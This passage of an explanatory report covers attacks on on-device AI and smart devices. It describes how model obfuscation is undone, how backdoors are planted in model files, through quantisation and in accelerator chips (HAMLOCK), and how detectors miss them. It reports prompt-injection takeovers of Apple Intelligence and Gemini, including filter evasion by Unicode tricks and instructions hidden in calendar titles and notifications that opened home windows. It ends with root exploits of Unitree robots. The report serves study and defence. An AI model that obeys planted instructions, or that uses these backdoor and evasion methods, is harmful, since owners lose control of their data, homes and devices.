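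Firmware-style checks would not have helped the recipient of such a picture, because their copy of SafetyCore is official and unmodified. Google's public log of official app versions can expose unauthorised modifications that carry a valid signature, according to Google's *Android Security*, but it would show nothing wrong here.

### Hiding the model's structure

A vendor that has to put its model on other people's phones can at least make the copy hard to understand. Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023) built *ModelObfuscator*, a tool that disguises LiteRT models in five ways. It replaces the names of the layers (the successive stages of the calculation) with random strings and moves the weights from the model file into the engine's compiled code. It also records false dimensions for the layers, adds false connections between them and inserts extra layers that don't affect the result. A modified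 engine ignores these decoys, so the model still produces the same outputs.

The researchers tested the obfuscation on ten models, two of them from real Android apps. Five existing analysis methods each worked on eight to ten of the models before obfuscation and on none afterwards. Standard tools also could not calculate adversarial examples, because they could not read the models. The obfuscated models ran about 1 per cent slower and used about 20 per cent more memory. The modified engine grew by 9 to 126 megabytes, depending on the model, though smaller model files partly offset this.

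A year later, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *DynaMO* that an attacker could undo this protection in 5 to 20 minutes per model. Their program records the weights as the engine loads them, much as an attacker would get round encryption. To find the decoy layers, it makes one layer at a time pass its input on unchanged. If the final answer stays the same, the layer is a decoy. The program recovered 98.76 per cent of the weights.

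DynaMO is also the name of the countermeasure in the same paper, which avoids ever restoring the true weights. In the simplest case, one layer multiplies its input $x$ by weights $W_1$ and a later one multiplies the result by $W_2$. DynaMO picks a random number $a$, multiplies the first set of weights by it and divides the second set by it:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{a}W_2\right)\left(aW_1x\right) = W_2W_1x$$

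The answer is unchanged, but someone who records either set of weights gets the wrong numbers. The tool does this to many randomly chosen pairs and makes some of the decoy layers part of the calculation, so removing them changes the answer. The table compares the averages for the same ten models. The time is for 1,000 inputs on a Xiaomi phone.

| | No obfuscation | ModelObfuscator | DynaMO |
|---|---|---|---|
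| Weights recovered while the model runs | Not tested | 98.76% | 52.52% |
| Time | 73.9 s | 74.3 s | 74.8 s |
| Memory | 58.4 MB | 72.8 MB | 74.8 MB |

DynaMO adds little overhead to the older tool, but the drop to 52.52 per cent probably overstates how well it protects against adversarial examples. The figure counts a weight as recovered only if it matches the original. The altered layers together calculate the same function as the original layers, so they also have the same gradient with respect to the picture. An attacker who only wants to mislead the model could therefore use the altered weights as they are. The attacker would still have to identify what each layer does, and the program's success rate at this was far lower against DynaMO. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether someone could make adversarial examples from what the program recovered.

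Neither tool stops an attacker from feeding pictures to the model on their own phone and watching which ones the app blurs. These attacks succeed much less often than attacks that use the model's gradient, so obfuscation is still useful. It also makes it harder for owners and independent researchers to learn how the filter on a phone behaves, because they would have to take the model apart with the same tools an attacker would use.

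## Backdoors planted in model files and chips

The edited labels made the Wyze camera report every person as a package, so an owner could have discovered the problem by walking past it. That test would not reveal a backdoor, because the camera would report people correctly unless they carried the trigger, an object or pattern that the attacker had chosen. Accuracy tests miss a backdoor for the same reason, unless the test pictures happen to contain the trigger.

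### A branch that waits for a trigger

Conventional malware can hide behind an if-statement, which runs the harmful code only when some condition holds. A neural network normally has no such statement, since every operation runs on every input. Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, built one out of arithmetic. They trained a small separate network to recognise the trigger and attached it to the victim model, so that both receive the same picture. The combined output is

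$$y = m\,t + (1-m)\,f(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the original model's answer to the picture $x$ and $t$ is the answer the attacker wants. The mask $m$ is 1 if the small network detects the trigger and 0 otherwise. Without the trigger, the original answer therefore passes through unchanged.

The attacker doesn't need the vendor's training data and doesn't have to retrain the model. The researchers unpacked the compiled file into its graph, the network of operations that the data flows through. They connected the new branch between the input and the output, then repacked the file. To train the trigger detector, they pasted resized, tilted and brightened copies of five photographs of the trigger into thousands of public pictures.

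Thirty volunteers then took photographs with and without the triggers. The detector recognised a warning icon on a phone screen in 89.3 per cent of the photographs that contained it, a face mask in 73.2 per cent and a handwritten letter T in 58.1 per cent. The paper's headline success rate of 93.5 per cent is the detector's accuracy on all photographs in the icon test, including those without the icon. The extra branch lowered the accuracy of five standard image classifiers by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points and slowed them by less than 2 milliseconds per picture.

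Li and colleagues also tried the attack on 116 Android apps, and 54 of them ran normally with the altered model. That count doesn't measure how often the trigger worked in those apps. The researchers demonstrated the trigger in a few apps, including a traffic-sign app that read a stop sign with a sticker on it as "no stopping" and a cash-identifying app for blind people that took a marked 20-euro note for 500 Hungarian forints.

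Of the 62 failures, 34 were in apps protected against repackaging, for example by a signature check that stops a rebuilt app from running. The other 28 were compatibility problems, which the researchers thought an attacker could fix. VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus programs on a file, flagged none of the backdoored apps, since these programs mostly look for malicious code and the attack changes no code. *MalModel*, a 2026 successor, hides conventional malware in the model, where it can read text messages and take screenshots. This attack worked on 41 per cent of apps with on-device models.

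### Changed weights and hidden rounding errors

DeepPayload adds a branch that an analyst can see by opening the model file. An attacker can avoid this by changing existing weights instead, which leaves the graph unchanged. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) edited weights directly and achieved success rates above 96 per cent on four datasets and four model designs. The attacker they had in mind was a company hired to train a model. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) applied weight editing to models already on users' devices. Its attacker needs to know only the model's design, and the trigger can be a physical object.

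TYPHON, the method mentioned earlier that changes weights without retraining, is a more recent attack of this kind. Phone inference engines treat the model as read-only, so TYPHON first rebuilds it in a form that allows changes. The attacker can then plant a backdoor or make the model less accurate overall. The survey by Huang and colleagues gives no success rate for TYPHON, but it reports that a related tool worked on 327 of 403 apps from Google Play, which suggests that many apps would be open to TYPHON too. That tool, described in *THEMIS* by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, uses the same kind of edit for a harmless purpose. It plants a watermark, technically a backdoor, whose secret response lets a vendor recognise a stolen copy of its model.

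A supplier can also hide a backdoor that has no effect until someone quantises the model (converts its weights to lower-precision numbers), a step Google took with SafetyCore's model. The attack relies on the rounding errors that quantising introduces. Huang and colleagues describe a version by Ma and others that becomes active when the standard tools convert full-precision weights to 8-bit integers.

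Suppose, for example, that the trigger sends a signal of 1 through two connections into the same neuron (a unit that adds up its weighted inputs), with weights of 0.031 and −0.029. The two almost cancel, leaving 0.002. With a scale of 0.02, the quantised file stores the weights as 2 and −1, which stand for 0.04 and −0.02. These add up to 0.02, ten times as much as before. A hundred such pairs would raise the neuron's input from 0.2 to 2, which could be enough to change the answer.

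Quantising a model changes it, so a vendor that tests only the full-precision version hasn't tested the model it ships on the phone. The vendor could fix this by running backdoor scanners on the quantised file.

### HAMLOCK, a backdoor split between model and chip

All these attacks leave a complete backdoor in the model that runs on the device. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits the backdoor between the model and the AI accelerator. When the trigger is present, the altered model produces a signal but still gives the right answer. One circuit in the accelerator detects the signal, and another then changes the answer.

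The simplest version alters a single neuron in the first layer, which calculates

$$a = w \cdot x + b$$

where $x$ is the picture, $w$ the neuron's weights and $b$ a constant called the bias. The trigger is a square of 3 by 3 pixels. The attacker sets the neuron's weights to zero outside this square, so the rest of the picture has no effect on it. Inside the square, the attacker matches the trigger's pixel values to the signs of the weights, or the reverse, which makes the sum as large as possible. The attacker then adjusts the bias so that ordinary pictures give a result below zero and pictures with the trigger give a result above it.

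In the number format the researchers used, one bit records whether a number is positive or negative, so the first circuit only has to monitor that bit. When the result is positive, the second circuit raises the model's score for the attacker's chosen category above all the others.

A defender might inspect the first layer closely, so the researchers also made a version with three neurons in three randomly chosen layers. They used 100 ordinary pictures to find neurons whose removal had almost no effect on the model's accuracy, then adjusted the weights so that these neurons responded more strongly to the trigger. An ordinary picture may occasionally set off one of the three, so the circuit acts only when all three exceed their thresholds.

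The table gives the range of results for both versions. Success means that a picture with the trigger received the attacker's chosen label.

| Test pictures | Success without the malicious chip | Success with it | Loss of ordinary accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1% | 100% | 0–0.4 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0–0.2% | 96.8–100% | 0.1–1.0 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.5–0.6% | 93.6–100% | 0.2–1.8 |
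| Photographs in 1,000 categories (ImageNet) | 0.1% | 93–100% | 0.8–2.8 |

With the chip, the one-neuron version succeeded every time, even after the researchers tried to remove the backdoor by retraining the model or pruning little-used neurons. The three-neuron version still succeeded at least 89.5 per cent of the time after these attempts. The circuits can also require a combination of triggers. In one test, two squares always activated the backdoor together, but neither had any effect alone. Amgain and colleagues propose adding a counter that would keep the backdoor inactive until a car had travelled a certain distance, long after any safety test.

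### What the detection tools found

The researchers tested six backdoor detectors on HAMLOCK and on DFBA, an existing backdoor contained entirely in the model. Four of the detectors check individual pictures. The table gives their AUC, which measures how well a detector separates pictures with the trigger from ordinary ones. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | What it examines | HAMLOCK | DFBA |
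|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, MNTD | The model as a whole | None detected | None detected |
| IBD-PSC, TED | Pictures, with access to the model's internals | AUC 0.47–0.51 | AUC 0.89–1.0 |
| STRIP, BBCaL | Pictures, using only the model's answers | AUC 0.37–0.60 with the chip active | AUC 0.40–0.63 |

IBD-PSC and TED detected DFBA but missed HAMLOCK, which is the best evidence that splitting a backdoor between the model and the chip makes it harder to find. Both tools examined the model without the chip, where it classifies even pictures with the trigger correctly, so they had no misbehaviour to detect. The other four tools also missed DFBA, so they probably missed HAMLOCK more because they are weak than because the attack is clever. It is still worrying that STRIP and BBCaL missed a fully active backdoor.

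The evidence that the circuits would escape detection is weaker. Amgain and colleagues designed them with commercial chip-design software but do not describe a finished chip. They estimated that the circuits would add at most 0.1 per cent to the accelerator's area. Power use would rise by 3.39 per cent in the most compact accelerator and by at most 0.05 per cent in the other two. The researchers argue that normal differences between chips would hide these increases, but they ran none of the hardware tests for malicious circuits. They also added the trigger, a square of nine pixels in a fixed position, to the pictures digitally, whereas DeepPayload's volunteers photographed real objects. Such a trigger would be hard to present to a home camera.

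### Who could do it, and what a signature would certify

Rowhammer is one way to carry out the bit-flip attacks described earlier. A program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the study of bit-flip attacks from models in ordinary frameworks to models compiled into executable programs. Amgain and colleagues consider bit flips less reliable than their own method, because the flips depend partly on chance and the attacker needs access while the device is running.

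| Attack | Who could carry it out | Would a signature or hash check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Added branch (DeepPayload) | An intruder who can replace the model file, or a supplier | Yes, if the change came after signing |
| Changed weights (TYPHON) | An intruder who can replace the model file, or a supplier | Yes, if the change came after signing |
| Backdoor activated by quantisation | The supplier of the full-precision model | No, because the vendor quantises the model before signing it |
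| Bit flips in memory | An intruder who can run a suitable program on the device | No, because the stored file does not change |
| HAMLOCK | A chip maker, alone or with a model supplier | Only if someone compares the weights with a clean original, and the circuits would remain |

If a model is signed after someone has planted a backdoor in it, the signature is valid for the backdoored version. Phones and cameras that check the signature will then accept that version and reject a cleaned copy, because the cleaned copy doesn't match the signature.

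Checking a model when it loads still helps against intruders. Li and colleagues advise app developers to verify the model file's signature whenever the app runs, and MMGuard, covered in a later section, checks the model's hash at start-up. Like a check on the Wyze camera's settings, these checks are safest where an intruder cannot remove them.

A chip maker could carry out the HAMLOCK attack alone if a device manufacturer sent it a clean model to install. Amgain and colleagues consider it practically impossible for the manufacturer to check the weights against its original once they are inside someone else's chip. If the model came from a public repository with the three neurons already altered, there might be no clean original to compare it with. The attack requires control of both the model and the chip, so an ordinary burglar could not carry it out. The researchers consider only specialised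 accelerators for small devices, not general-purpose processors or graphics chips, and acknowledge that such attacks on AI accelerators have not been widely observed.

### Attestation of the running model

With attestation, a device gives another party evidence of what software or model it is running. One common method uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that records hashes of the software as it loads and signs the record. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) compares this method with ones that use tiny manufacturing differences as a chip's fingerprint. When a memory chip powers up, for example, each cell tends to settle at 0 or 1, and not even the manufacturer can copy the resulting pattern exactly. A vendor can tie a model to that pattern so that the model works only on the intended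 device. Heat and ageing flip some of the bits, so the device has to tolerate a few errors.

Such a fingerprint could expose a chip that someone swapped after manufacture, but it would not reveal HAMLOCK's circuits, because they are already in the chip when the vendor records the fingerprint.

In DeepAttest, a 2019 design, the vendor embeds a fingerprint in the model by slightly changing its weights. The device checks for the fingerprint with the help of an enclave before running the model. The owner still depends on the vendor, which has to prepare the model and could hide its own changes.

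### Looking for changes through the power supply

*Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) presents a check for altered models that device owners can run without the vendor's help or access to the weights. A processor's power use depends slightly on the numbers it is handling, so a changed model produces a different pattern of power use.

While the device is known to be clean, the owner runs the model on one fixed test input 500 times and records the power use each time. A filter removes most of the noise. The owner keeps one recording as the template and compares the other 499 with it to learn how closely a normal recording matches. To check the device later, the owner runs the same input five times and calculates how closely each new recording matches the template.

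A standard statistical test, the Mann–Whitney U test, then compares the five new values with the 499 old ones. It ranks all 504 from lowest to highest and calculates

$$U = n_1n_2 + \frac{n_1(n_1+1)}{2} - R_1$$

where $n_1$ is 5, $n_2$ is 499 and $R_1$ is the sum of the new values' ranks. If nothing has changed, $U$ should be around 1,248, half its maximum. If the new recordings are the five worst matches of all, their ranks add up to 15 and $U$ reaches its maximum of 2,495. The odds of that happening by chance are about one in 266 billion. Michscan raises an alarm when the probability of a chance result falls below a threshold that the owner sets, which in the experiments was at most one in 100,000.

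Paul and Zuzak tested four small models on a microcontroller, the kind of simple processor found in sensors and wearables. For each type of tampering, they made 100 altered copies of each model. They also ran 100 trials with each unmodified model. The table gives the range across the four models.

| | Correct with 3 recordings | Correct with 5 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model retrained with a backdoor | 59–84 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
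| Last layer retrained on false labels | 43–77 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Four weights altered by simulated bit flips | 9–27 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Unmodified model | 23–74 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

In a further test on one of the models, Michscan detected every change even when the researchers had altered only a single bit.

The results with three recordings make the perfect scores harder to trust. Michscan raised false alarms on an unmodified model in 26 to 77 of every 100 trials, although the threshold should have made them extremely rare. The researchers point out that the test needs at least five recordings to be valid. But too few recordings should mainly make changes harder to detect, not produce so many false alarms. Readings from the unmodified device probably varied more than the test assumes. An independent trial over weeks of normal use would show whether five recordings are enough.

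The paper measures the overhead as five extra runs of the model per check, which the device can do while idle, but gives no percentage for the loss of speed or the extra energy. The owner also needs a resistor in the power supply and equipment that takes 96 million measurements a second. They have to record a new baseline for every device and after every model update. In the experiments, the microcontroller signalled the start and end of each layer so that the recordings could be aligned. An owner with a sealed product might need another way to align them.

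Michscan is better suited to a factory sensor than to a phone, because the researchers assume a device that runs one application at a time. They also warn that a failing component or a change in temperature can cause a false alarm. Above all, the device has to be clean when the owner records the baseline. If the model already contains a backdoor, or the chip already contains HAMLOCK's circuits, the owner will record their power use as normal.

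## Apple Intelligence and Gemini taken over by text

An attacker has to alter the model or the chip to plant a backdoor, but can sometimes take over a language model with text alone. Anyone who can add a sentence to the model's input may be able to control what it does next, without changing any files or exploiting a flaw in the surrounding software.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When an owner asks an assistant to summarise an email, the app joins its own instructions, the owner's request and the email into one sequence of tokens. The model then calculates a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The app can mark where the email begins and ends, but the marks are tokens too, and an attacker can imitate them. The model is trained to follow instructions, and nothing in the calculation prevents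 it from following instructions in the email.

SQL injection, an older problem with databases, looks similar. A visitor to a website typed a database command into a search box, and the site pasted it into its own command. Developers now prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database treats the text only as a value to look up. The Wyze camera's set-up flaw was the same kind of mistake, and Wyze could remove it by correcting the code.

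Language models have no such correction, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. He thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, because every defence tries to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the model doesn't make. He advises assuming that some attacks will succeed and limiting the damage.

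### RSAC's attack on Apple's on-device model

Apple Intelligence includes a small language model that is part of the operating system and runs on the phone or computer. Apps reach it only through an interface that Apple controls. RSAC's *Rotten Apples*, a technical report from the organisation behind the RSA security conference, concludes that apps and users apparently cannot read the model's weights. The researchers also inferred that one filter checks every input for unsafe content and another checks every output. If either filter finds unsafe content, the request fails.

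This is better protection than Google gave SafetyCore's model, but it did not prevent a takeover. The researchers considered an attacker who controls part of the text in web pages, emails or PDFs that an app processes with the model. The attacker has to make the model follow a planted instruction and get past both filters.

The researchers made the model obey by using a Neural Exec, a string of characters that looks like gibberish to a person. An optimisation program calculates the string in advance, as is done for adversarial pictures. The same string works with any instruction placed inside it, even in the middle of ordinary text. The researchers got past the filters by disguising the forbidden words with a feature of Unicode, the standard for encoding text, meant for scripts written from right to left. The filters missed the words, which still appeared normally on the screen.

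Each test combined a randomly chosen task, such as correcting spelling, with a paragraph from Wikipedia and an offensive sentence for the model to produce. The attack succeeded in 76 of 100 tests. With a sample of that size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 67 to 83 per cent, but even the lower rate would be useful to an attacker who can plant the text in many places.

In these tests, an attack succeeded if the model produced the attacker's sentence. A hijacked model can use only the data and functions that the app gives it, so what else it could do depends on the app. In an app that summarises web pages, it could write a false summary or send the reader to a fraudulent login page. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, a summary for general readers, suggests that an attacker might reach health data in the fitness app SmartGym or family videos in the editing app VLLO, but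 these are possibilities, not test results. Petros Efstathopoulos, who leads RSAC's research, has said the team confirmed that the attack could add a contact to the victim's contact list. An attacker could use this to make their own number appear as a relative's.

Apple's filters might not have stopped such an action even without the Unicode disguise. They seem to screen for offensive or dangerous content, and a request to save a phone number contains neither.

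RSAC reported the attack to Apple on 15 October 2025, and Apple hardened its systems against it in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, released on 24 March 2026. RSAC knew of no real attacks, but estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million people had been using apps that exposed them. The estimate is rough because it is based on the number of App Store reviews and an assumption that 0.5 to 5 per cent of customers write one. Until the update, owners could do little except avoid apps that combined the model with sensitive data.

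### A calendar invitation that opens a window

Google's assistant Gemini runs on the company's servers, but it can read the owner's calendar and email, open apps on an Android phone and operate devices in the home. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) took Gemini over with calendar invitations, emails and shared documents, using their own accounts. The attacker needed only the victim's email address and a way to get the invitation into the calendar. Owners can restrict automatic invitations to known senders, but this doesn't block invitations from a colleague or former partner who is a known sender.

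Google had already tried to stop one part of Gemini from triggering another. A central model plans the work and assigns it to specialised agents, and the agent that reads the calendar could not start the agent that controls the home. But it did return event titles to the central model. The researchers wrote an instruction into a title, telling Gemini to open the windows after the owner's next reply. The owner asked about the week's events and, after Gemini answered, said thank you. Gemini then opened the windows. The researchers used the same method to start a boiler and turn on lights.

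They rated 14 scenarios by combining the harm an attack could do with how easy it is to carry out, a method adapted from a car security standard. The last column shows their estimate of the risk that would remain if a vendor added a full set of defences.

| Initial risk | Scenarios | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Opening windows, streaming video of the owner, stealing emails, a worm that spreads by email | Medium |
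| Very high | Stealing meeting details, phishing | Medium |
| High | Starting the boiler, switching lights, locating the owner, abusive messages | Low |
| Medium | Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Very low |
| Low | Disinformation | Very low |

Ten of the 14 scenarios (71 per cent, though the paper gives 73) are in the top three rows. The researchers did not test all 14 separately. They took the disinformation scenario from an earlier demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, and inferred the phishing and worm scenarios from their results on spam and stolen emails. The window scenario received the top rating because someone could photograph the owner at home and a burglar could climb in.

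Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. By late June, Google had extended Gemini's confirmation requests before sensitive actions, tightened its handling of web links and added classifiers to detect injected instructions. It reran the researchers' attacks and variations of them, and said that the defences worked. Google called the scenarios theoretical in its statement, although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video against the working product.

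### How the attack came back

The estimate of the remaining risk was sensitive to small changes in scoring. The researchers scored the ease of an attack from 0 to 3 on six factors, including equipment, expertise and preparation time. They assumed that an attacker facing all the defences would need a cluster of graphics chips and months of work. The average score was 1.17, just below the limit of 1.2 for an "unlikely" attack. One more point on any factor would have made the attack "moderately likely" and the risk of an opened window high again.

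By August 2025, Or Yair, one of the three authors, had found a way past Google's actual defences through trial and error. *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), published by SafeBreach, the security company where he works, describes how he hid instructions in phone notifications. Anyone who can send the owner a WhatsApp, Slack or text message can trigger such a notification. Google had blocked instructions set to run when the owner says thank you, but Gemini still opened the window if it had just asked whether to open it and the owner had said yes.

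Yair therefore had Gemini ask two questions at once. One was about the window, and Gemini asked it in a language the owner didn't speak or put it in the text of a link, which the voice assistant displays but doesn't read aloud. The other was harmless, and the owner's yes to it also authorised the action on the window. The same method worked on boilers and lights. It could also be used to write to Gemini's long-term memory, which the owner's other devices share.

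The owner's approval gave no protection because Gemini generated the request for it in a conversation the attacker was already influencing. A later section covers approval requests that the model cannot write or answer itself.

Google confirmed in November 2025 that improved classifiers stopped these attacks, and The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used them outside the research. TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* describes another attack, from January 2026, in which Miggo Security used an invitation to make Gemini summarise the owner's private meetings in a new calendar event. The attacker could read that event in many company calendars. Google has since blocked this attack.

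### Where a model runs and what it can operate

The harm a hijacked model can do depends on the tools connected to it, not on where it runs. RSAC's tests made Apple's on-phone model produce text, while Gemini, running in a data centre, opened a window in someone's home. Firmware checks would have found nothing wrong in either case, but owners can disconnect some of a model's tools.

Where the model runs matters more for repairs. Apple released its update 160 days after RSAC's report, and each owner then had to install it. Google took 89 days to confirm its fix for the notification attack. *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Google made the change on its servers, so users had nothing to install. Two cases can't show that cloud vendors write fixes faster, but a fix on a server reaches everyone at once, including people who never update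 their phones.

A cloud vendor can also notice an attack more easily, because every request passes through its servers. With a local model, the hostile text may never leave the phone, and no one can examine it afterwards unless the app or operating system keeps a record. RSAC's finding of no real attacks is therefore weak evidence that none took place. David C advises developers to log the model's inputs, outputs and tool use, and to watch for failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts.

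Logs alone are of limited use to an owner. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which most attacks counted only if the model's final answer also hid what it had done. Participants managed this 8,648 times. The records of tool use would have exposed the attacks, but the researchers consider such records too long and complex for people to check in practice.

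Gemini can't run without a connection, so hostile text can't steer it while the phone is offline. Hostile text in an email or document already on the phone can still steer Apple's model. The model could then give a false summary or change local data, but it couldn't send stolen data until the phone reconnected. The phone also can't get the fix while it is offline.

### How well training and filters hold

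Vendors train models to give the owner's instructions priority over anything in a document or message. This seems to help, as attacks on the 13 models tested in the competition succeeded in between 0.5 and 8.5 per cent of attempts, depending on the model. But an attacker can keep trying. If attempts at the lowest rate were independent, 200 of them would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

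Automated attackers can make those attempts cheaply. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), 16 AI agents at Google DeepMind shared notes as they searched for text that would work. They had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. In every scenario, a model was doing a job for a user when a tool returned a result containing planted text. The attack succeeded if the model then made a specific tool call unrelated to the job. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt.

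| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

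Gemini 4 Argon looked immune until an equally capable model attacked it. A vendor that tests only with older models as attackers may therefore get a perfect score that won't hold against newer ones. The planted requests were harmless, such as recording someone's pulse, so the results may overstate how often a model would do something plainly dangerous, although some requests that could cause harm, such as starting a boiler, also look harmless.

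Kurakin and colleagues switched off the filters that Google normally runs outside its models. In a separate test with the filters on, a swarm using a different attacking model succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. The scenarios and the number of attempts also differed, so comparing the two tests doesn't show how much the filters contributed.

None of these models is small enough for a phone, and attacks do not always carry over from small models to large ones. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found that text tuned on smaller open models did not work on leading models such as GPT-5. This gives phone owners little protection, because an attacker can practise on their own copy of the phone's model, as with SafetyCore.

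Filters have trouble catching hidden instructions that contain nothing offensive. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that tested 19 models with 41,824 attacks, found that chatbot safety classifiers transferred poorly to instructions hidden in documents and web pages. In tests of *MINE* (2026), a filter that removes passages it scores as irrelevant to the owner's question, an attacker who knew how it worked still succeeded 4.76 per cent of the time on one set of documents and 23.20 per cent on another. A filter can also block attacks by discarding the document, including the information the model needs. Two rival filters had low attack rates on the first set, but the model then answered fewer than 10 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 85 per cent with MINE.

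*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine ways to stop a model from revealing secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a check on the output in ordinary program code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Apple's output filter had a harder task, because it had to recognise anything harmful rather than specific secrets the developer knew in advance, and RSAC's disguised words got past it.

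### Limiting what the model may do

Limiting a model's permissions can protect the owner even when an attack goes unrecognised. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. For example, a stranger may not open the owner's windows, so an assistant that has just read the stranger's invitation may not open them either. Nassi and colleagues propose a similar rule, under which Gemini could not start another agent after reading outside data unless the owner confirmed it.

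Such a rule makes the assistant less convenient. An owner might want the heating to come on an hour before the guests in the calendar arrive, which requires the assistant to read an invitation and then operate the boiler. Under the rule, the owner would have to approve that separately. This may be more trouble than it is worth for a boiler, but it seems worthwhile for windows and door locks.

The limits also have to be narrow. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent for Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. Its developers chose the agent's tools by hand and gave it a temporary access token that the owner could revoke at once. But they did not use Home Assistant's own interface for language models because it excluded administrative tasks, so their agent had wider powers than the standard one. The token lets the agent use a tool whether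 or not the owner wants that particular action. Someone who hijacks the agent can therefore use the token too, until the owner notices and revokes it. The developers sensibly left critical devices out of their test home.

Limiting what an assistant can control does not stop it from passing on a false report. In another of Yair's demonstrations, Gemini read out a fake message, supposedly from the owner's manager, asking the owner to upload research documents to a shared folder. Gemini did not need control of the home or the files, because the owner would do the uploading. Blocking Gemini from reading notifications would prevent the attack, but the owner would lose that feature. An owner who keeps it has to rely on training and filters to catch the false message, or check the original on the phone before acting on it.

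## Unitree robots and two ways to take one over

A robot comes with motors, cameras and microphones already connected, whereas Gemini could open a window only because the owner had connected it to the home. The Chinese company Unitree makes four-legged robots such as the Go2 and humanoids such as the G1, and researchers have taken control of them in two ways. They have used flaws in the Bluetooth set-up to gain root access. They have also left the software unchanged and used carefully worded requests to make the robot's language model order harmful movements.

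### Root access over Bluetooth

On 20 September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed the Bluetooth flaws under the name UniPwn. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) lists the affected robots as the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) adds the humanoid R1.

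Owners use Bluetooth to connect a new robot to their Wi-Fi. The robots encrypted this exchange, but they all used the same key and the same trivial check of who was connecting, so anyone who knew the key could pass as an authorised user. The set-up program also had a command injection flaw like the Wyze camera's, which gave attackers root access. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the severity at 7.3 out of 10.

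As with the Wyze camera, verified boot would not have prevented the break-in, but it might have stopped an intruder from keeping access. Makris warned that someone could hide malicious code in the start-up routine and block new firmware without the owner knowing. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found no such protection on the Go2. Anyone with physical access could copy or replace its firmware through a USB port, and the owner had no way to verify what was running. NVD lists another Go2 flaw from 2026, in which a fixed key protected the firmware updates.

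Huang, Li and colleagues found that a stranger could use Unitree's cloud service to register a new or reset robot to their own account, or to cancel the real owner's registration.

### Unitree's response

The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025. In July, the company said a fix might take years, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from AHA!, a group of hackers in Austin, Texas. Unitree then stopped replying. Nine days after the public disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon, but AHA! checked the latest updates in early October and found that they did not fix the flaw.

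*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two more ways to gain root access to the Go2. One worked on firmware 1.1.11, which is newer than any Go2 version INCIBE lists as vulnerable to UniPwn. Laflamme and a colleague linked both attacks to a button on the handheld controller so they could trigger them again later. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) traces the pattern of flaws back to the older Go1, which had a backdoor-like flaw that allowed remote surveillance. It concludes that Unitree has not consistently carried security improvements over to new models.

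Unitree handled Laflamme's next report better. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes two attacks on the G1, one of which gave root access to anyone within Bluetooth range. Unitree's cloud service would decrypt a robot's key for any logged-in user, even one who didn't own the robot. The company fixed this within about two months and paid $5,000 in rewards. The flaws in the robot itself were harder to fix. When Laflamme published the details on 27 August 2026, nobody had confirmed a corrected firmware version for the G1 EDU, according to SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026).

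After UniPwn, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to use a separate Wi-Fi network and disable Bluetooth. He told IEEE Spectrum that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real".

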